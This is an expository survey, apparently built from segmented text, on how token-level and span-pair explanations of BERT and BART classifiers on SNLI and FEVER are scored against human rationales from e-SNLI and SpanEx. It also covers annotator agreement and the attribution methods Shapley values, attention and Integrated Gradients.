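# Agreement between model explanations and human rationales on SNLI and FEVER: token-level and span-level measures

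## The two tasks and the explanations being compared

Researchers can score explanations of a language model's decisions by how closely they agree with human rationales. The model labels a text, and an explanation method picks out the words or phrases that contributed most to that label. Researchers then compare these with the words or phrases that people marked as the reason for the label.

Many of these comparisons use tasks in which a model must judge whether one text supports another. SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) and FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) are the two datasets that recur. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares several kinds of explanation on these two because no other datasets had human annotations of the links between the texts.

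### The tasks

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI from photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a caption, without the photo, and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise and each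 new one a hypothesis, which made 570,152 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs and all five for 58%, with the most disagreement over neutral pairs, where the hypothesis might be true.

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) includes an example with the premise "Two women are running", the hypothesis "Two men are walking" and the label contradiction. Both sentences could easily be true of the world at large. They conflict only if they describe the same people at the same moment, and SNLI builds in that assumption by treating both as captions of one photo. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentences "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic", which contradict each other only if they refer to the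 same boat.

FEVER applies a similar judgement to factual claims. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. In a second round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough info. For the first two labels, they also recorded the evidence as whole sentences, so the original dataset does not show which words in a sentence determined the label. Under the strict guidelines for refutation, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer did not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships.

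A full FEVER system has to find its evidence in Wikipedia before it can judge the claim. Ray Choudhury and colleagues skip the search and give the model the claim and the evidence together. Claims labelled "not enough info" have no recorded evidence, so the researchers used an existing retrieval system to find related sentences for them. FEVER then has the same format as SNLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The label "supported" corresponds to "entailment", "refuted" to "contradiction" and "not enough info" to "neutral".

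### Why the label depends on both texts

In both tasks, the label applies to a pair of texts together. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with rewritten FEVER examples. In one, an evidence sentence calling Tim Roth an English actor supports the claim that he is an English actor. Changing "English" to "American" in the evidence makes it refute the same claim.

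Ray Choudhury and colleagues tie each label to relations between phrases. A contradiction needs at least one pair of phrases that exclude each other. They call these phrases antonyms, loosely enough to include "two women" and "two men". For entailment, every phrase in the hypothesis must match or generalise a phrase in the premise, as "dinner" generalises "French dinner". A neutral hypothesis contains something that is more specific than the premise or has no counterpart in it. If the premise is "Two women are running", then "Two people are running" is an entailment and "Two women are running to catch a bus" is neutral.

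A model can nevertheless get many labels right from one text alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" disproportionately in contradictions. This flaw remains in the data, and a hypothesis-only model in *Reading Why* (2026) still reached 64.8%.

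FEVER has the same weakness. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. Phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" were strong signs of a refuted claim. They also trained BERT with the evidence included and tested it on supported and refuted pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 86.2% on the original pairs and 58.3% on pairs rewritten so that the claim's wording did not help predict the label. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model compared the two texts, which is one reason to want an explanation of how it reached the label.

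### Three forms of explanation

A rationale is the part of the input that a person or a model gives as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for such explanations, describes rationales as "snippets that support outputs". By its definition, a rationale must be sufficient for the label but may leave out further evidence. In the running example, "women" and "men" would be enough on their own, and so would "running" and "walking".

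Researchers score each explanation against a human rationale, called the gold annotation. The e-SNLI dataset contains these rationales as highlighted words for SNLI, and the SpanEx dataset contains them as linked phrases for both SNLI and FEVER.

A model's explanation is based on attribution scores, which estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to the prediction. Sorting the pieces by score gives a ranking, and the top pieces serve as the explanation. Sun and colleagues distinguish three forms of explanation, whose pieces are single tokens (words or word pieces, the smallest units a model processes), pairs of tokens with one from each text, or pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens). The table shows what a sensible explanation of each form could look like for the running example.

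| Form | What gets a score | Two top-ranked pieces | Possible pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token explanation (TokenEx) | One token from either text | "women"; "walking" | 8 |
| Token-pair explanation (TokenIntEx) | One token from each text | "women" with "men"; "running" with "walking" | 16 |
| Span-pair explanation (SpanIntEx) | One span from each text | "Two women" with "Two men"; "are running" with "are walking" | 100 |

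The counts in the last column follow from the sentence lengths. Each sentence has four tokens, which makes eight tokens and sixteen cross-sentence pairs. Each sentence also has ten possible spans, from a single word to the whole sentence, which makes a hundred cross-sentence span pairs. Real inputs are longer, and the number of span pairs grows quickly with length, so in practice a method has to propose a short list of candidates.

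Token explanations are the most common form, but they leave out the relation the label depends on. A reader who sees "women", "men", "running" and "walking" highlighted has to work out which words are related. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, tried to fix this by grouping correlated words from the two sentences. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that the words in such a group can come from anywhere in the text and need not form a meaningful phrase.

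The benefit of spans is easier to see on a longer input. One FEVER claim reads "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA", and the evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County, California. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, shows how the three forms of explanation might look here. The top tokens could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token-pair explanation might link "USA" with "California", which is a real association but does not justify the label. A span-pair explanation could link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is the connection needed to judge the claim. The drawback of spans is that they also include words that contribute little or nothing to the prediction. In the running example, "Two" and "are" enter the explanation although both sentences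 contain them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two separate because an explanation can have one and lack the other. Suppose a classifier that receives only the hypothesis, like the one Gururangan and colleagues trained, labels "Two men are walking" a contradiction. An explanation that linked "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier never received "women" and "running" from the premise. An explanation consisting of "walking" alone might be faithful, but most people would think it a poor reason for the label.

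Agreement with a gold annotation is, strictly speaking, neither plausibility nor faithfulness, though researchers often call it plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, defines plausibility as the alignment between a model's rationales and human ones. Sun's thesis is more careful and treats agreement as a proxy for plausibility. The distinction matters because a program measures agreement by comparing two lists of words, without anyone reading or judging the explanation. On faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the words in the explanation.

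### Matching words and matching pairs

Researchers can measure agreement at two levels. Token-level agreement compares all the tokens in an explanation with all the tokens that people marked, ignoring any pairing. Interaction-level agreement compares the pairs, so a pair counts only if people linked the same two words or phrases. Token explanations contain no pairs, so they can only have a token-level score.

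Choosing between token-level and interaction-level agreement can change whether an explanation is judged good or bad. Suppose annotators linked "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", and a method links "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". The method has perfect token-level agreement because it picks the same four tokens, but zero interaction-level agreement because it matches neither pair. The zero is the right score, since being a woman does not rule out walking.

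For BERT on SNLI, Sun and colleagues' best span-pair explanations scored 78.26 out of 100 at the token level but only 57.40 at the interaction level. They conclude that pairing words or phrases in a way people would find plausible "remains challenging". The scores support this, but the method improved on chance much more at the interaction level than at the token level. Randomly chosen span pairs scored 76.96 at the token level, little more than one point lower, and 33.82 at the interaction level, more than 23 points lower. Random pairs probably score so well at the token level because SNLI sentences are short and the links people marked cover much of them, so even random spans contain mostly the right words.

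## What the annotators marked and how far they agreed

The gold annotations for SNLI and FEVER come from three projects. Annotators highlighted single words for e-SNLI, selected whole sentences for FEVER and linked pairs of phrases for SpanEx. Their instructions affect which explanations can score well. Their level of agreement indicates how much a gold annotation would change if someone else had made it.

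### Highlighted words in e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added human explanations to SNLI. Mechanical Turk workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then wrote a sentence using those words to explain it. The researchers asked them to focus on what was not obvious and to ignore anything the hypothesis repeated from the premise. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation and test pair has three.

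Camburu and colleagues set different minimum highlighting requirements for each label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds that workers on entailment pairs could also highlight words in the hypothesis.

| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one | Optional, but encouraged |
| Contradiction | At least one | At least one |
| Neutral | Not allowed | At least one |

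Camburu and colleagues barred workers from marking premise words in neutral pairs so that they would not confuse the two sentences. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, lists the rule under quality control. The rule is therefore not evidence that people ignore the premise when they judge a pair neutral.

In one published example, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". The worker explained the neutral label by writing "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". That reason uses two words from each text, but the worker could highlight only the two in the hypothesis, "daughter" and "mother".

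This rule penalizes a model that relies on the premise. If the model reached the label by comparing "woman" in the premise with "mother" in the hypothesis, a faithful explanation would rank both words highly, and "woman" would count as a mistake. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot make this mistake because it has no premise words to rank. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral, so the rule can noticeably affect an average score. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) avoids the problem by using highlights for entailment and contradiction only.

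The highlights are also sparse. In the same study, they cover 18% of the words, mostly verbs, nouns and adjectives. DeYoung and colleagues counted about two separate highlights per training pair, averaging 1.8 words each. A gold "span" in e-SNLI is therefore usually a word or two, much shorter than the phrases in a typical span-pair explanation.

Many of the highlights are probably also incomplete. For neutral and contradiction pairs, Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation that gave just one valid reason. In the example from the previous section, a worker could highlight "women" and "men" and leave out "running" and "walking". A model that ranked "running" first would then lose points even though its reason was valid.

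Entailment pairs required a fuller justification, and workers often failed to give one. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations by hand and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment, compared with 9.62% overall. One cause was that workers, who had an incentive to be brief, often gave one argument where several were necessary. The researchers graded only the explanations, but workers built these from the highlighted words, so the highlights probably have the same omissions.

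### Evidence sentences in FEVER

FEVER's annotators chose each claim's label themselves and selected the evidence at the same time. Thorne and colleagues showed them the introduction of the Wikipedia page about the claim's main subject, along with sentences from linked pages. Annotators could add other pages, and the researchers advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

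FEVER annotators selected whole sentences, so the gold annotation includes many words that have no bearing on the label. DeYoung and colleagues, who included FEVER in their benchmark, report an average evidence length of 31.3 tokens in the training set. If a sentence about Tim Roth's nationality and career supports the claim that he is English, the words about his career are also part of the gold annotation. A token-level explanation consisting only of "English" would be correct but would recover a tiny part of that annotation.

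The evidence in FEVER also comes entirely from Wikipedia, so the gold rationale never includes words from the claim. e-SNLI has the opposite rule for neutral pairs, where annotators could mark only words in the hypothesis. Neither annotation records the comparison between the two texts.

Thorne and colleagues tested how complete the evidence was by giving 1% of the data to expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia. The experts selected 95.42% of the sentences that regular annotators had selected, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences. Much of the gap came from claims with a lot of evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from his filmography.

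A model that picked one of the missing sentences would therefore lose points for valid evidence. To address this, the organisers of a 2018 competition on FEVER annotated any new evidence the competing systems retrieved and added it to the test set, as described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018).

DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless classify the rationales in both e-SNLI and FEVER as "more or less" comprehensive by default. The experts' results and the one-reason rule in e-SNLI make this doubtful, so a low precision score on either dataset may partly reflect good reasons that the annotators did not mark.

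### Linked phrases in SpanEx

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx to record the connections between the texts. It covers 3,865 instances from SNLI's test set and 3,206 from FEVER's. Three professional annotators with university degrees worked on every instance, after practising on 200 from each dataset and receiving two rounds of feedback. Like the e-SNLI workers, they saw the correct label.

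The annotators linked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest meaningful phrase, shorter than the whole text, that has a clear relation to a phrase in the other text. A low-level span is the shortest piece inside it that still has such a relation. In the running example, "Two women" and "Two men" form a high-level pair, and "women" and "men" form the low-level pair inside it. The annotation tool showed a grammatical analysis of the sentence to suggest where phrases begin and end, but annotators could choose other boundaries.

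The annotators also labelled each pair of spans as antonyms (described in the previous section), synonyms or hypernyms. Synonyms denote the same thing, such as "two young children" and "two kids". In a hypernym pair, one span is more general than the other, and the annotators recorded which text contained the more general one.

Annotators had to follow rules based on the relations tied to each label. They had to mark an antonym pair in every contradiction, could not mark one under any other label, and had to link every part of the hypothesis in an entailment. Ray Choudhury and colleagues returned instances that broke these rules for correction. The annotators were justifying a label they had been given, with relations the researchers had chosen, although the researchers describe the result as a record of human decision-making. For instance, every contradiction in SpanEx contains an antonym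 because the rules required one, so this pattern is not a finding about people.

#### What the computer added

To save effort, annotators did not have to link identical words at the low level. The researchers added these links automatically as synonyms, leaving out pairs made up only of very common words such as "the". (The paper's main text exempts identical phrases at the high level too, but its printed guidelines tell annotators to link them.)

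At the low level, SpanEx has more automatic links than human ones. The SNLI part contains 17,872 automatic synonym links and 10,887 human links of all types, while the FEVER part contains 37,109 and 5,822. If the gold annotation includes the automatic links, an evaluation therefore mostly tests whether an explanation connects repeated words, especially on FEVER.

The researchers also labelled every span that an annotator had left unlinked as a "dangler". Danglers matter most in neutral instances. In the earlier example, "Two women are running to catch a bus", the label is neutral because of the dangler "to catch a bus". A span-pair explanation cannot reproduce this phrase because it has no counterpart in the premise. This is common in neutral FEVER instances, where SpanEx contains 4,082 high-level danglers in the claims but only 554 high-level links from a general phrase in the evidence to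 a more specific one in the claim. On such instances, interaction-level agreement mostly measures whether a model finds the matching parts of the texts rather than the parts that make the label neutral.

#### What SpanEx leaves out

Ray Choudhury and colleagues dropped the 16.8% of FEVER instances that had more than one evidence sentence, because explaining them would require links between the evidence sentences. This excludes the Rodney King claim from the previous section, whose evidence comes from the Wikipedia pages on the riots and the county. SpanEx therefore covers the simpler part of FEVER, and scores on it may not hold for claims that need several steps of reasoning.

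SpanEx is also the only source of gold words for FEVER in Sun and colleagues' comparison of explanation types. They used the individual tokens in SpanEx's links as approximate gold words. For SNLI they could use both e-SNLI and SpanEx, but the two set very different standards. On an entailment pair, an e-SNLI worker could highlight a single premise word, while a SpanEx annotator had to account for the whole hypothesis.

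### Agreement on words and sentences

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as a kappa score, which corrects for chance. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction is large for highlights because most words are unmarked. If two people each highlighted 18% of the words at random, they would mark the same 3% and skip the same 67%, so they would agree on about 70%.

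For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.743 and an F1 score of 0.799 on 9,807 test pairs. F1 compares one person's highlights with another set and combines the share of each that also appears in the other. They describe agreement across their datasets as substantial or better.

However, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of all three, including that annotator's own vote. Whenever the annotators disagree about a word, they split two to one, so one annotator in three disagrees with the majority, but two of the three pairs of annotators disagree with each other. Two annotators therefore disagree twice as often as an annotator and the majority do. If the majority highlights about as many words as each individual, a kappa of 0.743 against the majority implies a kappa of only about 0.49 between two people. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for a model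 scored against one person's highlights, as it would be on e-SNLI's training set.

The kappa for FEVER is higher, at 0.854, but it comes from only 24 documents. Members of DeYoung's team annotated these and compared the results with the existing evidence. Their task was also easier because they chose whole sentences from a single document, which in this version of FEVER has 12 sentences on average, and agreeing on a sentence meant agreeing on every word in it. The team had also removed the "not enough info" claims and any claim with support in more than one document. The two kappas therefore do not show that people agree more about the reasons for a label in FEVER than in SNLI.

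### Agreement on linked phrases

For SpanEx, Ray Choudhury and colleagues counted how many pairs one, two or all three annotators had marked. Exact matching requires two annotators to choose the same words for both spans, while relaxed matching requires only that their spans share at least one token in each text. The percentages below are calculated from those counts, which exclude the automatic links. The last column gives the agreement on relation type among pairs that all three annotators marked. It uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement.

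| Dataset and level | Matching | Distinct pairs | Marked by one person | Marked by all three | Kappa for relation type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high | Exact | 13,164 | 52% | 24% | 84.56 |
| SNLI, high | Relaxed | 8,671 | 11% | 65% | 72.22 |
| SNLI, low | Exact | 7,437 | 54% | 11% | 86.45 |
| SNLI, low | Relaxed | 6,834 | 45% | 20% | 68.96 |
| FEVER, high | Exact | 14,188 | 47% | 33% | 70.93 |
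| FEVER, high | Relaxed | 10,514 | 17% | 68% | 74.65 |
| FEVER, low | Exact | 3,957 | 61% | 15% | 91.89 |
| FEVER, low | Relaxed | 4,744 | 44% | 33% | 87.52 |

The total in the last row may be unreliable. Relaxed matching should merge similar pairs and reduce the total, as it does in the other three cases, but here the total rises, possibly because some pairs were counted more than once.

Under exact matching, about half of all high-level pairs were each marked by only one annotator. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because it counts a pair once whether one person or three marked it. When each person's marks are counted separately, a high-level SNLI pair marked by one annotator had a 56% chance of being marked identically by a given other annotator. For low-level pairs, the chance was 43%.

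#### Boundaries and choices

At the high level, much of the disagreement is about where phrases begin and end. The share of SNLI pairs marked by all three annotators rises from 24% to 65% when overlapping spans count as a match. High-level spans are several words long, and one annotator might link "are running" with "are walking" while another leaves out "are". But this rule is very lenient, because two long phrases can match when the only word they share is "the".

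Low-level spans are usually a single word, so annotators have little room to disagree about boundaries. Relaxed matching raises the share for SNLI only from 11% to 20%. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from annotators linking different words altogether.

Agreement also varies with the type of relation. For exact matches, Ray Choudhury and colleagues report the following shares of high-level pairs that all three people marked.

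| Relation | SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 38% | 47% |
| Hypernym, with the general term in the hypothesis or claim | 26% | 6% |
| Hypernym, with the general term in the premise or evidence | 9% | 1% |
| Antonym | 14% | 9% |

Annotators agreed most on synonyms, which can occur under any label. They agreed much less on antonyms, which make a pair a contradiction, and on links from a general term in the premise to a more specific one in the hypothesis, which make the pair neutral. The high overall figure for FEVER is almost entirely due to synonyms, which account for 93% of the high-level pairs that all three annotators marked. Many of these are probably the same name appearing in both the claim and the evidence.

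Longer spans explain some of the difference. High-level antonym spans in FEVER average 6.5 tokens, compared with 2.5 for synonyms, and a longer phrase has more possible boundaries. But low-level antonym spans are only one or two words long, and all three annotators still marked just 13% of the antonym pairs in SNLI and 20% in FEVER. The gold annotation is therefore least stable for some of the links that matter most to the label.

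#### Why they agreed on the relation type

The kappas for relation type look high next to these figures, but Ray Choudhury and colleagues calculated them only for pairs that all three annotators had marked. The top score of 91.89, for low-level FEVER pairs, is based on 589 of the 3,957 distinct pairs.

Annotators who have chosen the same two phrases have little room to disagree about the relation between them. "Women" and "men", for example, can hardly be synonyms. The label narrows the options further, since the rules allow an antonym only in a contradiction and exclude a more general premise phrase in an entailment. These limits alone will often lead three annotators who know the label and follow the rules to pick the same relation.

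The kappa is lower under relaxed matching in three of the four cases. This may be because moving a phrase's boundary can change the relation. If the premise mentions a "French dinner" and the hypothesis a "dinner", linking the whole premise phrase gives a hypernym, while linking only "dinner" in both texts gives a synonym.

#### Complementary reasons

Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that annotators who marked different low-level pairs were often giving complementary reasons. In the running example, one person might link "women" with "men" and another "running" with "walking". Both would be right, even though they marked no pair in common.

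This explanation is reasonable for contradictions, where a single antonym pair satisfies the rules. It works less well for entailments, where every annotator had to account for the whole hypothesis. The counts also cannot separate a second good reason from an oversight or a poor choice, because the researchers checked only whether the marks fitted the label. The models' predictions depended more on pairs that more annotators had marked, which is some evidence that widely shared links are special.

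The gold annotation depends heavily on whether differences between annotators are treated as valid reasons or as errors. For high-level SNLI pairs under exact matching, accepting every annotator's links gives 13,164 pairs. Requiring two annotators to agree leaves 6,275, and requiring all three leaves 3,225. An explanation could therefore match a pair in the largest set that is missing from the smallest.

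### Different reasons for the same label

Highlights and links show which words people chose, but not always why. *LiTEx* (2025) examines 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three written explanations of the same label. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict, information missing from the premise, and knowledge of social norms. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one kind. The share was highest for entailment pairs, at 78%, and lowest for neutral pairs, at 48%.

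Some of this variation may come from wording. Under the study's guidelines, "Tall and short are not the same" is an explanation from word meaning, but "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is one from logical conflict, though most readers would take these as the same reason. Two annotators still applied the categories consistently, reaching a kappa of 0.862 on 201 other explanations.

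Other differences are real differences in reasoning, even when the highlights match. In one *LiTEx* example, two workers both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people do not usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* also includes the reverse case, in which workers highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation. Matching highlights are therefore an unreliable sign that two people had the same reason, and there is no obvious reason to expect a match between a person and a model to be more reliable.

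The e-SNLI workers were given the label, so they could disagree only about the reasons for it. The FEVER and SNLI annotators chose the labels themselves and sometimes disagreed about them. Thorne and colleagues had five people label 7,506 FEVER claims and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6841, close to the 0.7 that Bowman and colleagues reported for SNLI.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of disagreement together in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*. They applied the *LiTEx* categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, two small inference datasets in which the same people chose the labels and explained them. Both datasets draw on MultiNLI, which is similar to SNLI but not identical, so the figures may not transfer exactly. For each dataset, the researchers studied four annotators who had worked on the same items.

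Even when all four annotators chose the same label, their reasons often differed. On those items, two explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI the figure was still 54% for items where the four annotators used all three labels, so agreement on the label only weakly predicted agreement on the reason.

Annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, and this relation was stronger than the reverse. Hong and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. The categories probably contribute to the difference between the two relations. An explanation that points to missing information nearly always goes with a neutral label, but annotators can give several kinds of explanation for a neutral label.

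One exception involved a hypothesis that an author's hunches about agency management were unrealistic. Two annotators noted that the premise did not say so. One concluded that the hypothesis might be true or false and chose neutral, while the other chose contradiction. Comparing only their labels would not have shown how similar their reasoning was.

Individual annotators also had consistent habits. In LiveNLI, 54% of one annotator's explanations relied on background knowledge about how the world usually works, compared with 16% of another's. Hong and colleagues could not look for such habits in e-SNLI because the dataset does not identify its annotators. The training set has one annotation per pair, so if the 6,325 workers differed in similar ways, a model's score on a pair depends partly on who annotated it.

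## How token and span explanations are extracted from a model

Researchers extract these explanations from a trained classifier. Given "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the classifier scores each of the three labels. Researchers then use one of several methods to calculate the attribution scores behind an explanation with respect to one of these label scores.

Sun and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and BART, on each dataset and explained their predictions with three techniques. Each technique has a version for single tokens and a version for token pairs. A further procedure converts the token-pair scores into span-pair scores, making nine methods in total.

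| Technique | Score for a single token | Score for a token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Shapley value | Bivariate Shapley |
| Attention | Attention between the token and a marker at the start of the input | Attention between the two tokens |
| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise attention attribution |

The model scores every label, so researchers must also choose which label to explain. The word "walking" might count towards contradiction and against entailment. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared attribution scores with human highlights. They explained the correct label even when the model had predicted another. This makes the scores and highlights easier to compare, because the e-SNLI workers also justified the correct label. But when the model is wrong, the explanation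 is for a label it did not predict.

### Scores for single tokens

#### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to explain predictions. The tokens are the players, and the model's score for a label is the payoff. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty input one at a time and noting how much the score changes when a given token arrives. The token's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

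φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all tokens, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out token i. The term f(S) is the model's score when it is given only the tokens in S. The fraction is the share of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Suppose only "women" and "men" can be removed from the running example. Using invented numbers, let the probability of contradiction be 0.30 with neither word, 0.30 with "women" alone, 0.40 with "men" alone and 0.90 with both. "Women" adds nothing if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. "Men" adds 0.10 or 0.60, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.90. The score of 0.25 does not show that "women" contributes only when "men" is present.

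An exact calculation requires the model's score for every subset of tokens. The running example has eight tokens and so 256 subsets. An input of 27 tokens, about the average for e-SNLI, has 134 million. Sun and colleagues therefore used Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, which fits a linear regression to the model's scores on a sample of subsets. The regression gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With eight tokens, a subset of one token has 20 times the weight of a subset of four.

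A language model cannot skip a missing token, so something has to replace it. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over possible replacements, and a common shortcut treats the tokens as independent. Words in a sentence are not independent, so many of the resulting inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suspect that such inputs distort the scores.

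#### Attention weights

BERT represents each token as a list of numbers and updates this list in a series of layers, each time adding information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much information comes from each token. BERT-base, the version Sun and colleagues used, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that have their own attention weights. It adds a marker to the start of the input, and the classifier bases its prediction on the marker's final representation.

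Sun and colleagues score each token by the attention between it and this marker in one head of the last layer. The method takes little compute because a single run of the model produces the attention weights.

A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large contribution to the prediction. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) examined one attention head of a BERT model that had labelled a pair of texts a contradiction. Much of the attention involved the marker that separates the texts, but those connections contributed little to the prediction. The largest contribution came from connections between "don't" in one text and "I know" in the other.

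Attention weights are also never negative and do not depend on which label a researcher wants to explain, so they cannot show that a word counted against that label.

#### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change after a tiny change to the input. It can be zero even for an input that affected the output. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a number x rises from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the reason the output is 1.

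Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a neutral baseline and adding up the gradients on a straight path to the actual input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, x contains the numbers that represent each token, and the baseline sets them all to zero. A token's score is the sum of the results for its numbers. Usually, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the baseline, so users can check the calculation.

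The path passes through points that do not represent real words, which Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) mention in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* as a reason to doubt the method on text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero baseline is not a valid text either, though they found that it worked well.

#### Why the methods disagree

Two sound methods can divide credit for the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Shapley values split the output of 1 equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat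 subjective" to prefer one answer.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every local additive method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Low agreement with human rationales can therefore be due to the choice of method rather than to the model.

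### Scores for token pairs

#### Bivariate Shapley

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, extend Shapley values to pairs. To measure the influence of token i given token j, they use the same formula but keep only the subsets that contain j. In the invented example, the influence of "women" given "men" is half of 0.50, or 0.25, and the influence of "men" given "women" is half of 0.60, or 0.30.

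The two directions of influence between a pair of words can differ greatly. Masoomi and colleagues explained a model's verdict on the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. Sun and colleagues average the two directions into one score per pair, such as 0.275 for "women" and "men", so the score doesn't show how the directions differ.

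Two words can also rank highly as a pair without interacting, if each strongly affects the prediction on its own. Suppose "women" and "walking" each add 0.20 to the probability of contradiction regardless of the other words. Each direction still scores half of 0.20, so the pair scores 0.10.

#### Attention between the texts

The attention version scores "women" and "men" by averaging the attention weights between them. Sun and colleagues take the weights from a single head in the model's last layer.

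For BERT, this choice has a basic flaw, because the classifier uses only the marker's final representation. In the last layer, attention from "women" to "men" affects only the final representation of "women", so changing that weight would not change the prediction. The weight may still reflect a comparison that the model made in earlier layers. Span pairs built on these weights nevertheless had the best interaction-level score on SNLI.

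#### Layer-wise attention attribution

Hao and colleagues apply the idea of Integrated Gradients to attention. They start with all attention weights at zero, raise them gradually to their actual values and add up the gradients along the way:

score(i, j) = A(i, j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA) / ∂A(i, j) dα

A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. A connection scores highly only if its weight is large and the prediction is sensitive to it. Attention between two words in BERT's last layer would score zero, because the prediction does not depend on it.

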